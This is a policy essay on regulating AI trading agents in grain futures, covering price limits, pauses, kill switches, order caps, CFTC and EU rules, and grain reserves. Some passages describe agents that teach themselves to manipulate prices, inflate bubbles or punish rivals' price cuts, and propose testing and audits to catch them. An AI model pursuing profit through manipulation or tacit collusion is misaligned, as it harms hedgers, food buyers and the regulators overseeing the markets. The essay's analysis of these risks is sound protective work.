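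The evidence is mixed on whether price limits pull prices toward them. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that Taiwanese share prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. *Do Daily Price Limits Act as Magnets?* (Arak and Cook, 1997) found no such pull in US Treasury bond futures, and perhaps a slight calming effect.

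For food prices, *On Commodity Price Limits* (Janardanan, Qiao and Rouwenhorst, 2019) is more useful because it covers commodity futures. It found little evidence that speculators caused prices to hit their limits. The price changes mostly lasted, which suggests they reflected real news. While futures were locked at their limits, traders turned to options, but option prices were biased predictors of where futures would trade next.

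Two grain episodes fit this account. Corn rose 7.29 percent on 30 June 2021, exactly the 40-cent limit then in force, so buyers might have paid more if the exchange had let them. In early March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chicago wheat for May delivery closed at its limit several days in a row, while the expiring March contract, which had no limit, traded well above it. A miller who wanted to hedge with the May contract that week could hardly find a seller.

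Price limits have therefore mostly delayed justified price moves, which has done hedgers some harm. But if 500 agents misread a report and caused a price spike, the price should fall back once people had checked the figures. The CFTC could count how often the price move on a limit day reverses within a week. If reversals became more common as agents spread, that would suggest that agents were causing some of them.

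### Short pauses

A pause of a few seconds is meant for moments when market makers have withdrawn and each order moves the price too far. CME Group's system pauses a contract when stop-loss orders could set off a chain of trades across a wide range of prices.

The best evidence that a brief trading pause can work comes from the Flash Crash of May 2010. According to the joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 stock index futures in 14 seconds, largely with one another, while adding only about 200 to their net position. Trading then paused for five seconds, and when it resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single case can't prove it, and the sellers may have been nearly finished anyway.

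The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares continued to fall, and some traded at one cent. Wheat has a similar gap. RRFN notes that spring wheat, which trades on the MIAX exchange, kept a 60-cent limit when the limit for Chicago and Kansas City wheat was 35 cents. A fund that could no longer buy in Chicago could push spring wheat up by another 25 cents. The exchanges would have to coordinate their limits to prevent this.

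A trading pause can go badly wrong, as it did in China in January 2016. New rules there paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5 percent soon after the opening, and the fall reached 7 percent within a minute or two of trading resuming. Because the two thresholds were so close, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do it immediately. The regulator dropped the system the next day.

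Pauses may also need to be longer for trading agents. Market makers can return within ten seconds, but people cannot reread a crop report that quickly. If 500 agents have misread the figure for wheat stocks, they will probably send the same orders again when trading resumes. A ten-minute pause would give merchants time to check the report and decide to sell, but hedgers could not trade during it.

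A planned pause might do this with less disruption. The exchange could close the market for ten minutes whenever the USDA publishes its monthly supply report, collect orders, and reopen at the single price that matches the largest volume of buy and sell orders. Nobody would gain from reacting within a second, and the orders of well-informed merchants would count as much as those of fast programs. The CFTC and the USDA reached an agreement in 2026, so they might be able to study the idea together.

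### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels an agent's waiting orders and blocks new ones. There is a strong case for having one in case an agent malfunctions. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Its staff first removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. With a kill switch, they could have stopped all the orders before finding the fault.

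Deciding who should control a kill switch is harder when many customers use one model. A user can stop one agent and a broker can stop all the agents connected to it, but only the model's provider can stop every account, and the provider may not know which of its customers are trading. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the UK central bank is exploring such switches.

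Switching off every agent that runs on one model could also do damage. If those agents supply 40 percent of the orders waiting in the wheat market, a given purchase would move the price about 1.7 times as far without them (1 ÷ 0.6). Millers whose agents had bought only half of a hedge would also be left exposed to the rest of the risk. A regulator could reduce both problems by letting the affected accounts keep making small offers near the current price and complete hedges that a person had confirmed.

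### Suspending a market

An exchange or a government can also stop trading for days or years. The London Metal Exchange closed its nickel market for about a week in March 2022 and cancelled a day's trades. The closure delayed a fall in the price but did not produce an orderly market. When trading resumed with a daily limit on price moves, the price fell straight to the limit on several days, and very little was traded.

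India has gone much further with food. It suspended futures trading in wheat, rice and two pulses in early 2007. In December 2021 it suspended futures trading in seven groups of crops, including wheat, rice, chickpeas, soybeans and mustard seed, and has renewed that suspension several times.

There is little evidence that this made food cheaper. A government committee under the economist Abhijit Sen reported in 2008 that it could not establish whether futures trading had raised prices, partly because the contracts had existed for only a few years. Indian wheat prices rose less than world prices in 2007–08, but the government had also banned exports and was supplying subsidised grain. Wheat prices climbed to a record by January 2023, while the 2021 suspension was still in force, because a heatwave had damaged the 2022 harvest.

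Researchers at India's BIMTECH and IIT Bombay concluded that the second suspension had not brought down retail prices and had left farmers and traders without a common reference price. They mostly compared prices before and after the suspension, and war and weather also moved prices. Still, a long suspension is a poor response to trading agents because it is certain to prevent hedging and its benefit is unproven. A short one makes sense if delivery has broken down or the exchange can't tell which trades are valid.

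### Order caps, testing and human approval

Firms and exchanges can block many erroneous orders before they reach the market. An order-size cap of 500 contracts stops an agent that tries to buy 20,000 instead of 200. A rate cap stops one that sends thousands of orders a second.

Neither helps much against correlated behaviour. If 500 accounts each buy 20 contracts, every order passes, but together they buy 10,000. A broker could instead cap the net buying of all the agents connected to it at, say, 1,000 contracts a minute, which would spread the same purchase over ten minutes and give sellers time to respond. However, a cap on the group creates a queue, and agents may learn to send their orders early to get to the front. Random delays of a few minutes would avoid this. In Wang and Saxena's simulated markets, separate schedules made agents act together less.

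Tests have to cover groups of agents for the same reason. An agent that buys 20 contracts on a false drought report may look harmless on its own. A useful test would give hundreds of copies the same false report and measure their combined order. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Approval works better when the person is asked one question about something unusual, such as why an agent has requested a position ten times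 its normal size.

### US and EU rules for trading programs

The CFTC nearly made many of these controls compulsory. Regulation AT, its 2015 proposal, would have required automated trading firms to cap their order sizes and message rates, test their programs and keep a kill switch. Trading firms objected most to a clause that would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect their source code without a subpoena.

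A 2016 revision softened that clause and limited the rule to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. That threshold would have been a poor fit for shared agents, because 500 accounts trading 40 contracts a day each reach 20,000 together, but none would have come close to it individually.

In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three principles that apply only to exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, check all electronic orders against risk controls before they trade, and tell the CFTC promptly about any significant disruption. Each exchange decides how to do this, so it can change its controls as agents change, which a detailed rule written in 2015 would have made harder. But an exchange sees only the orders it receives, so it can't tell how a firm tested an agent or whether customers of several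 brokers are using the same one.

The EU also regulates the trading firms. Under rules in force since 2018, a firm that uses algorithms must notify its regulator, test the algorithms, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The rules cover any program that decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human intervention, so they apply to LLM agents.

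EU firms also have to report which person or algorithm made each investment decision. This requirement is similar to the order label described earlier and shows that such a label is practical. However, each firm chooses its own codes for its algorithms, so if 40 firms rent the same language model, the regulator sees 40 unrelated codes. The EU could largely fix this by adding a field for the underlying model.

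### Intent, agreement and agents that teach themselves

Correlated mistakes don't break conduct laws, because nobody intended or agreed to them. The law on manipulation and price-fixing is relevant to agents that learn to move prices or to stop competing, but legislators wrote it with people in mind.

To prove price manipulation in the United States, the CFTC has to show that a trader could influence the price, that the price became artificial, and that the trader caused this and intended it. Evidence of intent usually comes from what people wrote or said. At the 2015 trial where a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, or placing orders he meant to cancel, the programmer who built his software testified that Coscia had wanted a decoy to pump the market. In 2019 Kraft and its former parent company agreed to pay $16 million over claims that Kraft had bought about $90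 million of wheat futures to push down the price of the wheat it used. The CFTC's complaint drew on internal emails.

A firm whose agent taught itself the same tactic may have no such emails. The planning programs of Dou and colleagues learned to create a bubble and sell out of it, although their designers rewarded only profit. A second US rule, against fraud, also covers recklessness, which is easier to prove than intent. But it requires deception, and a firm that buys openly and keeps what it buys may not have deceived anyone.

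US antitrust law on price-fixing requires an agreement. Sellers may legally watch each other's prices and charge the same, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a case cannot proceed on parallel behaviour alone. EU law also covers looser coordination, but still generally requires contact between the firms. Two agents that learn separately to avoid a price war fall outside both laws.

One of several proposals to change this comes from the economist Joseph Harrington. His *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) suggests banning certain pricing rules outright, such as those that punish a rival for cutting its price. Regulators would not need to prove an agreement. They would test the pricing program instead, and the enforcement audit is one way to do that. But sellers also match a rival's lower price in normal competition. A ban that made them afraid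 to respond to price cuts could raise food prices, so the rule would have to target responses too large to make sense except as threats.

California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 2026 it has banned the use, as part of an agreement, of shared pricing software that draws on competitors' data, and has made such cases easier to bring. This could cover meat packers that agree to use one pricing service, but not packers whose agents learned by themselves to coordinate prices.

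Another option is to hold a firm liable if it used an agent without reasonable testing and the agent then manipulated a price or punished competitors. No one would have to prove what the agent "intended". For example, a grain merchant would have a defence if it had tested its agent in a simulated market, found that it didn't retaliate against a price cut, and kept the results. This seems the most workable of the proposals, provided that the duty to test falls mainly on companies that build or sell the agents, since a miller hedging ten contracts can't test a large language model. The law would also need to protect firms that find a problem and report it, or they would have a reason not to test.

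### Where regulators stood in late 2026

The CFTC has raised the right questions about agents but has not yet proposed any rules. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) describes one session on how advanced AI might change derivatives markets and another on agents that carry out transactions for their users. The speakers and organisations it lists come from technology, finance and policy groups, and none represents farming or food. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach that takes account of the risks and asked the industry for comments. WatersTechnology reports that the CFTC has been meeting firms that want to build AI models into trading advice software and into exchanges themselves.

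The agency has been quicker to relax rules for software companies. In March 2026 its staff let a cryptocurrency wallet maker offer access to derivatives without registering as an introducing broker, a firm that brings customers to the market. Lofchie, in *CFTC Grants IB Registration Relief for Crypto Wallet Software Provider*, sets out the terms. The company had said it would not hold customers' assets, issue explicit buy or sell signals, or have any discretion over how orders were carried out. In September the staff extended similar relief to providers of passive software in general, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Frees Non-Custodial Software Developers From Broker Rules* (2026).

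The March terms would exclude an agent that chooses its own trades, but the software that passes on its orders might still qualify. If a customer runs a downloaded model and connects it to a passive trading screen, possibly neither the customer nor the screen's provider has to register, because the customer is trading for only one account and the provider doesn't choose the trades. The registered broker behind the screen would still have duties. The March letter also made the software company and its partners jointly liable for violations arising from the service, which gives the provider some reason to check what customers connect.

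The Bank of England has been more explicit about the danger. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could amplify volatility by reacting together to a shock (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion and threats to liquidity in November (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank has also been working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on herding.

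The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It also describes a real case of similar strategies amplifying a price move, in which hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, although the effect on other markets was limited. That case involved hedge funds in a bond market, and the Bank's warnings about agents are judgements about what could happen. This evidence justifies testing and better records more clearly than it justifies restricting agents in grain markets now.

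### Grain data, reserves and export bans

If a price stays high because harvests have failed or governments have panicked, measures that affect the grain supply will help more than safeguards on an exchange.

One of these is better information. After the price spikes of 2007–08 and 2010–11, the G20 set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), hosted by FAO, which publishes supply and stock estimates for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Good stock figures make people and agents less likely to pay more because of a shortage that does not exist. But China, which holds roughly half of the world's wheat stocks by USDA estimates, does not publish how much it has.

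Like the USDA's reports, AMIS can be a source of shared errors. It could reduce this risk by publishing a range with each estimate and showing where its figures differ from the USDA's.

Public grain reserves work more directly. For wheat, the release that cut the price rise from 20 to about 7 percent in the earlier example would take about 16 million tonnes. Storing and financing that much wheat costs about 20 cents a bushel every three months, or about $480 million a year in total. Importers buy roughly 200 million tonnes a year, so a price rise 13 points smaller would save them about $5 billion. On these figures, the reserve saves importers at least as much as it costs if such a shortfall happens at least once in about eleven years. The estimate leaves out spoilage and assumes that private owners keep storing as much as before, though they would probably store less if the government stored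 more.

Announcing a release from a food reserve may be enough to lower prices. In May 2008 the world rice price began to fall steeply after news that Japan might sell some of its imported rice to the Philippines, before any of it had shipped. Better harvest prospects also contributed to the fall. A reserve can backfire if the government buys during a panic and competes with poorer importers, or if it promises to defend a price that traders know it can't afford to defend.

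Exporting countries could do even more good by not banning exports. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to consider importers before restricting food exports, but the rules have done little to stop them. In 2022 members agreed not to block food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid, but these purchases are a small part of the trade. India's ban on exports of ordinary white rice in July 2023 helped push world rice prices to their highest level in about 15 years. Governments impose such bans to keep food affordable at home, so they are more likely to avoid them if they can give poor households cash or subsidised grain instead.

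### Matching failures to safeguards

| Failure | Safeguard to try first | Position in late 2026 | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent malfunctions | Order-size and rate caps, kill switch | Compulsory for EU firms; US exchanges must check orders | Leaves hedges half finished |
| Many agents misread the same report | Group tests, then a pause long enough for people to check | No general requirement for group tests; most pauses last seconds | Hedgers can't trade during the pause |
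| Market makers withdraw and forced orders pile up | Short pause, with a price limit behind it | In place in Chicago | Traders rush to beat the halt or move to another exchange |
| Accounts on one agent build a large joint position | Reporting threshold for the group | Not in place | Catches hedgers who happen to use the same agent |
| Sellers' agents punish price cuts | Enforcement audit, with liability for untested agents | Proposals only | Discourages ordinary price matching |
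| Traders' agents hold back because they learned badly | Better training | Left to firms | Agents trade more, including on shared errors |
| Harvests fail or importers panic | Stock data, reserves and restraint on export bans | AMIS is running; exporters still impose bans | Governments buy grain when it is scarcest |
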